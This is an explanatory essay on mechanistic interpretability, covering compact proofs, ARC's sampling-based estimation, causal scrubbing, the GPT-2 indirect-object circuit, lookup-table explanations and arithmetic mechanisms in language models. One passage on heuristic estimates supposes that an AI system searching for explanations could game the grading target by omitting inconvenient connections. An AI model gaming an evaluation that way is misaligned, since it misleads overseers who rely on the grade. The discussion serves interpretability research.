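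The researchers tested the idea on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. For a typical neuron, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total input from features. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this share to 80%, but the crosscoder's reconstruction error also rose by about 20%. The bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model, and the paper states that the method is not yet practical for large models.

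### Estimates in place of proofs

An alternative is to give up the guarantee. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. A heuristic argument gives a best estimate of a network's behaviour that can change with new evidence. Gross and colleagues suggest such estimates as a possible remedy for compounding errors.

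If a single neuron's input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. This formula gives the average without running the neuron, while running it on 100 random inputs and averaging the outputs would typically get within about 0.06 of that value. In a wide layer, the next neuron adds up many such outputs, so its input is also close to a normal distribution, and a similar calculation can continue through the network with corrections.

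The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the compact-proofs project, has developed this approach. *Competing with sampling* describes the more concrete goal ARC adopted in 2025, which is to outperform random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. Sampling is much harder to beat than brute force. On the Max-of-4 task, running a network on 1,000 random sequences would typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points, far closer than any of the shorter proofs get, though without a guarantee.

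ARC conjectures that for any quantity people can estimate by random sampling, some method that works from the network's structure does at least as well. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents this as the matching sampling principle and suggests that it could supply a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers would then judge an explanation by how accurate an estimate it gives for a fixed amount of computation, instead of by the length and tightness of a proof.

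So far the main success is with random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) considers MLPs with randomly chosen weights and normally distributed inputs. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method passes an approximate probability distribution through the network without running it on any particular input. For wide networks, the estimates are more accurate than those from sampling, both in theory and in practice. It is not yet known whether anything similar is possible for very deep networks, or for narrow ones when high precision is needed. ARC has also launched a contest to improve the estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

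A random network has learned no algorithm to explain, but the result is still relevant because it handles the kind of unstructured noise that defeats worst-case proofs. A trained network mixes noise with structure, and an estimate that treats the structure as noise will be wrong. One idea ARC is pursuing is to describe a trained network's weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution. The explanation would specify the structure, and the estimate would treat the rest as random.

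Heuristic estimates also lack a protection that proofs provide. Gross told Filan that he wants a target that a powerful optimiser can't game, so that people could let an AI system search for explanations and grade the results. A misleading explanation can't push a proven bound above the truth, but a heuristic estimate might overstate a network's performance if the explanation leaves out an inconvenient connection.

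Even tiny trained networks are hard to understand. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. ARC would regard matching random sampling on one 432-parameter model in the collection as a major research breakthrough, and it generally considers matching sampling easier than fully understanding a network.

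## Depth as a causal account with no gaps

A compact proof has to allow for whatever an explanation omits, but it can assume the worst case for the missing part instead of explaining it. Causal completeness is more demanding because it requires every step to be included and explained. By this criterion, an explanation gets deeper as researchers fill its gaps.

Completeness matters mainly because it lets people predict the effects of interventions. Suppose a researcher attributes a behaviour to one attention head and predicts that removing the head will stop it. If a second head that the explanation omits takes over, the prediction fails, even though the explanation may have been short, general and true of the network in normal use. To predict the effects of untried interventions, a researcher needs to know every contributing part and how it works. Gaps also hide mistakes, because no experiment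 can contradict a step that nobody has described.

### Sketches and full mechanisms

The philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver distinguishes a mechanism sketch, which has gaps, from a complete description of a mechanism. Some gaps are easy to see, such as a box with a question mark in a diagram. Others are hidden behind placeholder words like "processes" or "encodes", which indicate that a part does something but not how. In explanations of how networks do modular addition, "the MLP layer doubles the angle" was a placeholder until Yip and colleagues described the integration that produces the doubling.

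Even if gaps make an explanation worse, Craver doesn't accept that the full trace is the best explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he denies being committed to "more details the better" and grants that people often omit details for legitimate practical reasons. In 2020, Craver and David Kaplan argued that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the contrast it is meant to explain. An explanation of why a network answers 8 rather than 3 can omit details that affect only its confidence, but an explanation of why it is 99% rather than 95% confident can't. This is close to Strevens's reason for omitting what makes no difference. For neural networks, researchers use interventions to find out which details are relevant to a given contrast.

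A complete explanation has to include every component that contributes to the behaviour and explain how each one works. A list of all the relevant heads is incomplete without an account of how each head works, and a full derivation of what one neuron computes is incomplete if other components also contribute.

Explaining a component in terms of smaller parts raises the same question about those parts. In a neural network, this process ends at additions and multiplications, but an explanation that goes all the way down to them just repeats the full trace. Researchers want a simpler account that has no gaps at its own level of detail.

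### Matching interventions on an algorithm and a network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when an understandable algorithm is a faithful simplification of low-level details that people know but can't follow. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, argue that interventions on the algorithm must have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, in which a researcher copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes a + b, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds c. On the input (7, 5, 4), those neurons should represent 12. If the researcher copies their activations into a run on (1, 2, 3), the network should output 12 + 3 = 15. If the neurons represented b + c instead, the copied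 value would be 9 and the output would be 1 + 9 = 10. The two algorithms give the same answer on every input, so researchers need interventions to tell them apart.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure faithfulness but notes that the theory does not specify which interventions to test. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers generally aim for an approximate match for large language models.

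Many features lie along directions that involve many neurons, so swapping individual neurons would not isolate them. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, typically a rotation, to rewrite the activations as a new set of variables. They swap some of these variables and then reverse the map.

A perfect score on the adding network would support the claim that it computes a + b and stores the sum in those neurons, but it would not explain how the earlier layers do the addition. An algorithm that passes the test therefore has no gaps between its steps, but it can still leave unexplained how the network carries out each one.

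### Testing everything a hypothesis leaves out

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a stricter test. A hypothesis specifies which parts of the network matter and what each represents, and the test simultaneously makes all the replacements that the hypothesis allows.

For example, suppose the input is three numbers, and the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, part D checks whether A or B succeeded, and nothing else matters. On the input (5, 6, 7), a researcher may then replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. The researcher may also replace the activation of any supposedly irrelevant part with one from a random input. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output, making such replacements at every step. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should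 perform about as well as before.

Redwood Research first tried this on a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Under the hypothesis, three heads pass important information to the output. When the hypothesis also included a claim about how two of these heads get their information, the network kept 88% of its performance. It kept 84% with a claim about the third head instead, and 72% with both claims.

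The second test was on induction heads in a two-layer language model. According to the standard account, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. This hypothesis recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers raised this to 86% by letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and by adding other paths for information.

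These percentages don't rank explanations by depth. The parenthesis hypothesis with both claims scored lowest partly because it was the most specific, so it allowed more replacements and had more ways to fail. A hypothesis that everything in the network matters allows no replacements, so it would score 100%.

An incomplete hypothesis can also score well. Networks sometimes have a rule of thumb that works on most inputs, along with other parts that suppress it where it doesn't apply. If the rule works on every test input, leaving out the suppressing parts improves the network's performance. The test also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data.

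One of the researchers later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what these percentages meant. The same researcher said causal scrubbing had helped convince the team to stop working on interpretability by making existing explanations look so incomplete. But another researcher reported that explanations of modular addition held up quite well in a similar test.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

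The best-known attempt to find a complete circuit in a language model is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model predicts "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm for this is to find all the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that is left.

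They found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Three groups do most of the work:

- **Duplicate token heads** detect that "John" has already appeared.
- **S-inhibition heads** use this information to stop later heads from attending to "John". (S stands for the subject of the sentence.)
- **Name mover heads** attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

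Two more groups, previous token heads and induction heads, detect the repeated name in another way. Negative name mover heads push against the correct answer, perhaps to limit the penalty when the model is wrong. Backup name mover heads act mostly when the ordinary name movers are missing. Wang and colleagues discovered the backups when they removed all the name movers and the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5%.

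To evaluate the circuit, they measured F, the average amount by which the logit of the correct name exceeds the logit of the other name. F(M) is the value for the full model M. F(C) is the value when they knock out every head outside the circuit C. They proposed three tests:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of components in the circuit. C∖K is the circuit without K, and M∖K is the full model without K.
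- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other components such that removing v as well as K makes a large difference to F.

A toy model shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose a main head gives an F of 3, and a backup head does nothing until someone removes the main head, when it gives an F of 2.7. No other component affects F.

| Proposed circuit C | Removed set K | F(C∖K) | F(M∖K) | Completeness score |
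|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main head only | Nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Main head only | Main head | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Both heads | Main head | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Both heads | Backup head | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both heads | Both heads | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The main head alone is perfectly faithful. But when the researcher removes it from both the circuit and the model, the circuit stops working while the model continues almost as before, so the score is 2.7, where a complete circuit would score close to 0. Adding the backup head to the circuit fixes this. The backup also passes the minimality test because removing it after the main head lowers F from 2.7 to 0, even though removing it from the intact circuit changes nothing.

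GPT-2 Small's performance, F(M), was 3.56. The circuit scored 0.46 lower, so it recovered 87% of that performance. Every head in the circuit also passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1%.

The circuit failed the completeness test. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets K, too many to check. Scores were small for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But when Wang and colleagues built sets one component at a time to maximize the score, it reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's F. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not explain why their effect was so large.

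Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It was more faithful than the full circuit, with a gap of only 0.1, but did much worse on the completeness tests that used random sets and whole groups of heads. Someone who checked only faithfulness would have judged the simpler circuit better.

The explanation also does not meet the requirement to explain each component. Wang and colleagues could not explain the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads or the effect of the MLP layers. They left the MLP layers running in all the main experiments, so the 87% is the performance of 26 heads plus every MLP layer. The model still did well when they knocked out any single MLP layer after the first, but it could not do the task when they knocked out all of them.

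Even so, the circuit helped them predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the correct name should cause errors. When they added a sentence that repeated the correct name, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the other name instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that people could have found these examples without the circuit.

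### The score depends on how researchers remove a part

Researchers can remove a component in several ways. Zero ablation sets its output to zero, mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs, and resampling replaces it with the component's output on a random input.

Suppose a head outputs 4 on every input, and later layers don't work without it. Zero ablation breaks the model, so the head looks essential. Mean ablation and resampling both leave the output at 4, so the head looks irrelevant. The methods can also give different results when the output varies. If a component outputs either 1 or −1, its mean may be 0, so mean ablation would give later layers a value they never normally receive, while resampling would still give them 1 or −1.

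Wang and colleagues found zero ablation too noisy, so they used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Knocking out a head therefore removed information about which name was which but kept the information that a name belonged in that place. The circuit is an account of why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", and it shouldn't be expected to explain why the model predicts a name at all. In Craver and Kaplan's terms, the choice of ablation helps determine which contrast the circuit explains.

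Redwood Research prefers resampling because it tests the clear claim that a part of the network carries no relevant information about the particular input. Zero and mean ablation can put the network into states that never occur in normal use. The team applied causal scrubbing to the indirect-object task, and one member called the results mediocre.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that results also depend on the test sentences. It used an automatic method to find circuits for the same task in GPT-2. A circuit found on ordinary sentences about two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those sentences, −0.41 on sentences with added filler, and −0.62 on sentences about three people. This is not the circuit Wang and colleagues found, but the range shows that a single score may reveal little about a task in general.

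*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applied the three tests to heads that let language models learn a task from examples in the prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the correct answer. An expanded circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model, scoring 1.26 with resampling and 1.62 with mean ablation for one type of label. The paper counts this circuit as complete within the layers it studied. But a circuit that outperforms its model must leave out something that lowers the model's performance, and an account of what the model does should include that.

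Published circuits can also contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined six circuits from the literature and found that removing 20% of the connections from two of them hardly changed how well they approximated the model.

### What passing a test establishes

The principles Hu and colleagues propose help distinguish between different claims about circuits. A fall in F after a knockout shows that a head matters, but not which operation it performs. Wang and colleagues got separate evidence of the name movers' operation by feeding names directly through the heads' OV circuits. The name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

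We can know each part's role without knowing how the parts depend on each other. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on mice, which have activity on both sides of the motor cortex while they prepare a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Each side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing one side alone would not have shown that its recovery depended on the other.

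The backup heads present the same problem, because removing one head at a time can't reveal that several heads compensate for each other. The completeness test therefore removes sets of heads. The high incompleteness scores from Wang and colleagues' search show that the circuit's organisation differs from the model's somewhere, which a faithfulness score of 87% can't rule out, even if the roles assigned to individual heads are correct.

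Hu and colleagues also recommend treating the choice of what to study, such as heads or neurons, as a hypothesis. They cite evidence that the algorithm behind a behaviour can stay much the same across training and model sizes while the components that carry it out change. So even a complete account of one model's heads could include details that don't matter to the algorithm.

### Several incompatible circuits can pass

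A complete explanation should rule out its rivals, but the tests often fail to rule them out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or check separately for "a but not b" and "b but not a".

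The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of about 536 interpretations each, in which every neuron's activations consistently matched some logical operation. They also started with only two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

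As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

Wang and colleagues' completeness test would probably eliminate some of these circuits. Méloux and colleagues counted a circuit as perfect if it gave the right answers after they deleted the rest of the network, which tests only faithfulness. If a network contains two redundant circuits, each can pass this test alone, but only the two together are complete. The completeness test doesn't help choose among the many interpretations of a single circuit, or between the two algorithms that passed the intervention test.

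The task may also make the problem look worse than it is. XOR has only four possible inputs, so the data put few constraints on what a neuron could represent. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four operations. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

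One response that Méloux and colleagues consider is to accept that explanations are not unique and ask only that they help people predict and control the network. Physics has a precedent in Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This approach seems reasonable for someone who wants a tool, but it means giving up on finding out which algorithm the network uses. Another response is to require that an explanation account for every state of the network and give causal reasons for leaving anything out. They also suggest testing each explanation against several criteria at once. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

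### A powerful enough map fits any algorithm

Another weakness of causal abstraction is the alignment map, which rewrites a network's activations before a swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly.

One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, so the activations contain enough information to identify the input. A complicated enough map can then convert them into whatever intermediate value the algorithm would have on that input. After a swap, the reverse map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The algorithm matches the network perfectly, but the map is performing the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

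Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on the indirect-object task. With powerful maps, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. They also matched an algorithm for the task to trained models too small to perform it.

The proof doesn't hold for linear maps, such as rotations, so one response is to allow only those, as most research already does. The test then depends on the assumption that networks represent features linearly, and there is evidence that some features are not linear. A test restricted to linear maps could miss these features, but allowing any map could lead a researcher to find an algorithm that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

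Description length is one possible way to account for the map's complexity, if researchers count the bits needed to state the map as part of the explanation. A map that computes the algorithm itself would then make the explanation longer, though the total would still depend on the description language. The demand to explain each component also supports counting the map, since a complicated map that nobody understands is an unexplained component. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, simpler maps became enough to reach a perfect score as the language models trained, which gives some reason to think that the map's complexity is informative.

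## Is a lookup table an acceptable place to stop?

Every explanation of a mechanism in terms of smaller parts has to stop somewhere. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, say that such explanations "bottom out" in components that a field accepts as basic for its purposes. For example, neurobiologists explain how the voltage inside a nerve cell rises by describing a channel in the cell's membrane. Positive charge pushes part of the channel's protein away, that part rotates, a pore opens, and sodium ions flow in. The explanation usually stops at molecules and ions. Chemical bonds have a quantum-mechanical explanation, but neurobiologists rarely need it.

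The stopping point depends on a field's interests, and it can change. Biologists first tried to explain the order of amino acids in a protein mainly by shapes that fit together, and later by weak hydrogen bonds instead. Machamer, Darden and Craver also require a complete description to have no gaps that make a step unintelligible, but they let the field at the time decide what counts as intelligible.

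Researchers explaining a neural network have to stop at a level above individual additions and multiplications, or they only repeat the full computation. A lookup table is a tempting stopping point because it gives the right output for every input it lists and is easy to read. Researchers disagree about whether "this layer looks up the answer" can describe a basic component or always leaves out a step.

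### How a language model recalls an athlete's sport

In December 2023, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team argued in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts, that a lookup table is sometimes the best explanation available. The team had tried to find out how the language model Pythia 2.8B maps an athlete's name to the sport they play. They used the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

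Researchers at Google DeepMind isolated five consecutive MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, that look up an athlete's sport. The input is a vector for the first name plus a vector for the surname, and the output represents the sport. They reported that these layers gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes, but they could not explain how the layers did it.

The layers can't just add up evidence from the two names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. If the basketball score were one number for the first name plus another for the surname, their two scores would have the same total as those of "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", so at least one of these invented names would also count as a basketball player. The layers have to respond to the combination of names. A single neuron can do this by computing ReLU(m + j − 1), where m is 1 if the first name is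 Michael, j is 1 if the surname is Jordan, and each is 0 otherwise. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else.

The team's first hypothesis was that many neurons work like this, each recognising certain full names and writing out everything the model knows about those people. Three experiments contradicted it:

- Cutting the connections between the five layers clearly hurt performance, so later layers depend on the work of earlier ones.
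- A neuron that recognises Michael Jordan should matter for every fact about him. Across nine such facts, the neurons that mattered for one were mostly not the ones that mattered for another.
- The neurons with the most direct effect on the answer did little of the combining. Typically, only about 23% of a neuron's special response to a full name came from its own nonlinear function. Earlier layers had already produced the rest.

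The second hypothesis had two stages. Early layers would turn each full name into an arbitrary code unlike any other name's, as a hash function does, and later layers would look the code up. If the early layers did only this, a classifier reading their activations could identify the sport no better than chance. A simple classifier did better than chance, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A looser version of the hypothesis, in which the early layers scramble the names but keep some information about the sport, fit the evidence better, but the team found it extremely hard to falsify.

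One neuron did have a recognisable role. It was usually more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and replacing its activation with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. However, this role doesn't explain how the model identifies baseball players, because the neuron partly amplified information that earlier layers had already computed. It also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links".

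### Why memorisation may leave nothing else to find

Google DeepMind blames the task for this failure. The team distinguishes general features, which many examples share, from example-specific features. "Has the first name George" is general, while "is Michael Jordan" is specific to one person. (Their terms are macrofeatures and microfeatures.) The argument goes as follows:

1. In pure memorisation, known examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't reveal Donovan Mitchell's team.
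2. No general feature of the input can therefore help to find the answer. If one did, people could use it to guess new cases, and the task would not be pure memorisation.
3. The network's intermediate states can then contain only general features that are irrelevant to the answer and combinations of example-specific features.
4. On a finite list of inputs, any neuron is exactly such a combination. If a neuron outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, its activation is 3 times "is LeBron James" plus 1 times "is Aaron Judge", and so on down the list. This is a lookup table, and the output of a layer is a sum of such tables.
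5. When a task has useful general features, some of these tables have a better description. A neuron in an image classifier might have high values for exactly the images with a vertical edge on the left. In pure memorisation there is no better description, so the explanation ends with the table.

Step 4 is true of every network, so it gives no reason to prefer tables. The neurons that perform numerical integration in modular addition also have tables, each with 3,481 entries. The argument depends on step 2 and on the assumption that nothing in training favors general features that don't help the network.

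The team doesn't count "plays basketball" as a counterexample to step 2, even though it is general and very useful, because the layers have to compute it first, so it can't help explain how they compute it.

Many real tasks fall between pure memorisation and pure generalisation. Most English nouns form the plural with an "s", but a model has to memorise exceptions such as "children". Google DeepMind calls this memorisation with rules of thumb. A researcher could hope to find the general features behind the rule, but the exceptions would still need a lookup table. Two kinds of facts can also be correlated, which lets a network store them together using less capacity than it would need to store them separately.

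Matching athletes to their sports is almost pure memorisation. However, a classifier that sees only the last token of a name predicts the sport better than uninformed guessing, and a name can also suggest where an athlete comes from. By the team's own argument, the five layers may therefore contain some general features worth finding, although the team expects clues from names to account for much less accuracy than the model achieves.

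### When a table hides a rule

Researchers may also stop at a table because they have not found the rule behind it. For example, they in effect treated the MLP layer in modular addition as a table until Yip and colleagues explained the layer. Nothing in the earlier accounts showed that the table could be explained further.

Some simple arithmetic, which is not from any of these papers, shows that a table's size is a poor guide to whether a rule lies behind it. The table for addition modulo 59 has 59 × 59 = 3,481 entries. Each answer takes log₂ 59, or about 5.9 bits, so the table takes about 20,500 bits, yet the one-line rule for modular addition generates all of it. The table of sports has 1,500 entries with three possible answers each, so it takes at most 1,500 × log₂ 3, or about 2,400 bits, but there may be no shorter way to state it.

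A rule of thumb would shorten the table of sports only slightly. Suppose a rule based on names got 60% of the athletes right and its mistakes were split evenly between the other two sports. Correcting the rule would take about 1.37 bits per athlete, or roughly 2,060 bits in total. The rule would save about 320 bits, minus the bits needed to state it.

If someone assigned the sports at random, the table would almost certainly have no shorter description. There are far fewer short descriptions than possible tables, so fewer than one in a million tables of this size can be shortened by 30 bits or more. But athletes don't choose sports at random, and no general method can prove that a particular table has no rule. For example, the output of a computer's random-number generator looks patternless to anyone who doesn't know the program, although a few lines of code produce it.

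The 2,400 bits also describe only the answers. Each neuron in the five layers has 2,560 input weights and 2,560 output weights, about 256 million in total. These weights serve many purposes besides recalling sports, but the table doesn't explain what any of them do.

### The facts and the way a layer stores them

Google DeepMind's argument is about rules that connect names to sports. Even if no such rules exist, there could be a rule for how the network stores the facts. You can't work out a person's phone number from their name, but you can find it in a phone book because the names are in alphabetical order. The team considers one possibility, in which each neuron provides a weak prediction and the network adds the predictions up. They did not know how to search efficiently through the many similar hypotheses.

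*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), from the Hazy Research group at Stanford University, describes how to build MLP layers that store chosen facts. Each fact pairs a key vector, such as one for "France", with a value vector, such as one for "Paris". A layer stores the fact if its output for the key has a higher dot product with the right value than with any other. The layer first turns each key into a short code for its value, then expands the code into a full output.

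Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler design. For an input x, the layer computes

MLP(x) = B φ(x), with φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrices A and G are random. B is the sum, over all facts i, of the matrices vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ, where kᵢ is the key and vᵢ the value. Substituting this into the first formula gives

MLP(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ · (φ(kᵢ) · φ(x)).

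The layer therefore compares its input with every stored key and returns a mixture of the values, weighted by similarity. Researchers call this a Hebbian memory. With random A and G, the similarity is roughly proportional to the square of the dot product between input and key. Suppose the input is the key for France, and its dot product is 1 with itself, 0.3 with the key for Japan and 0.2 with the key for Egypt. The weights are then 1, 0.09 and 0.04, so the output is the Paris vector plus 0.09 times the Tokyo vector and 0.04 times the Cairo vector. Paris gets the highest score as long as the three value vectors don't overlap much.

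With more facts, the unwanted contributions add up and can outweigh the right answer. Garcia and colleagues prove that, when the vectors point evenly in all directions, a layer can avoid this with a number of parameters proportional to F log F, where F is the number of facts. No design can improve on that rate if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, because F answers with F possibilities each take F log₂ F bits, as in the arithmetic for the athletes.

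This account of storage explains things that the table doesn't. For example, it predicts that facts with similar keys will interfere with each other. It also explains why two layers can hold the same correct table but differ in how reliably a transformer recalls facts from them. Attention passes the MLP layer only an approximate version of the key, so the right value has to beat the others by a large enough margin that the error doesn't change the result. When Garcia and colleagues put layers with complete tables into a transformer, it recalled the facts reliably only once the smallest margin was well above zero.

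For some purposes, though, the table is enough. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer around a fixed MLP layer that stored which author wrote which book. They then replaced this layer with one that had 10% of the facts changed, without retraining anything else. The edited model scored 0.999 on a measure of correct edits, unchanged facts elsewhere and correct answers to paraphrased questions, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method. Both fact-storing layers came from ordinary training, so making the edit required knowing which facts to store but not how the layer stored them.

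None of this shows how a trained language model stores its facts. Garcia and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, any MLP layer is exactly equivalent to a memory of examples it has processed, once the measure of similarity is adjusted. But the modular-addition layer, which follows a rule, would also be equivalent to a memory of stored sums, so the theorem can't be used to tell a table from a rule. The condition also requires at least as many examples as neurons. Each of Pythia's layers has about 10,000 neurons, so the 1,500 athletes are too few for even one layer.

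Trained layers also need fewer parameters than constructed ones to store the same number of facts. Garcia and colleagues' best design needs 6 to 10 times as many as a trained layer. Dugan and colleagues' design needed about 20 times as many, or about 4 times when they trained its two parts instead of calculating the weights. Trained layers seem to use either a better version of these schemes or something else. Their parameter counts grow with the number of facts at about the same rate as in both designs, but we can't infer the mechanism from this, because the two designs work differently from each other.

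The researchers' analysis covers only constructed layers in one-layer transformers. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a shorter account of the work, Garcia, Liu and colleagues call it "constructive, rather than mechanistic" interpretability and list fact storage in pretrained models as an open question. They have shown that a table of unrelated facts can have a further explanation. This weakens the case for giving up on explaining Pythia's five layers, though nobody has yet found such an explanation for them.

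### Three accounts of addition in language models

Addition is a good test because it has a known rule, yet researchers have reported finding lookup tables in a model that does it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal mechanisms of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to a review, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review*, they found that the model adds with learned heuristics and "lookup table" features instead of a standard algorithm. One such feature is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5.

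A lookup table of last digits already contains part of the rule for addition. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, but the table needs only 100 entries, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. The same feature works for 36 + 59 and 16 + 29. The 100 entries follow from addition modulo 10, so the model might produce them with a more systematic mechanism.

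In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view by studying single neurons in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late MLP layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, while others respond to properties such as the first number being even. Each adds a little to the logit of 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a "bag of heuristics" and place it between a robust algorithm and memorisation.

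Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types of heuristic. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that fit the pattern fell by 29% on average, from an initial 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The bag of heuristics also helps to explain mistakes. Problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. A weakness, which they acknowledge, is that people defined the types after looking at the neurons. A neuron counted as an example if its strongest responses overlapped enough with the expected pattern, so the 91% partly reflects how broad the categories were.

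*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) looked at the activations for whole numbers instead. It found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent a number on a helix, made up of a straight line and circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Describing a number this way takes only nine quantities. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position on the circle with period 10, so the position on that circle gives the last digit. The line and the circle with period 100 give the approximate size.

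To test it, they ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its activations for the first number with the helix for a different number. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer for the new number by 7.21. Using the model's real activations for that number raised it by 8.34, while using a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix from the activations hurt addition about as much as removing the activations entirely.

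Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for a and b to the final position, MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer. The helix for a + b fits the activations at the final position very well, which is good evidence that the model represents its answer this way. It is weaker evidence for the clock algorithm, because the pizza algorithm also produces waves in a + b. GPT-J also gets only 80.5% of the sums right, whereas an exact clock would make no errors.

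In words, the last two accounts contradict each other. One says that language models do arithmetic without a robust algorithm, and the other names an algorithm. They even describe some of the same weights, since both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. But the neurons that one group calls heuristics could be the parts that read the other group's helix. Take an invented neuron that computes

ReLU(cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.9),

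where s is the sum. It is active only when s ends in 5. Someone who looks at its activations sees an entry in a table of last digits, and someone who looks at its input sees a position on the circle with period 10. Similarly, ReLU(cos(2π(s − 50)/100) − 0.8) is active for sums from 40 to 60 and from 140 to 160, which looks like a heuristic about ranges.

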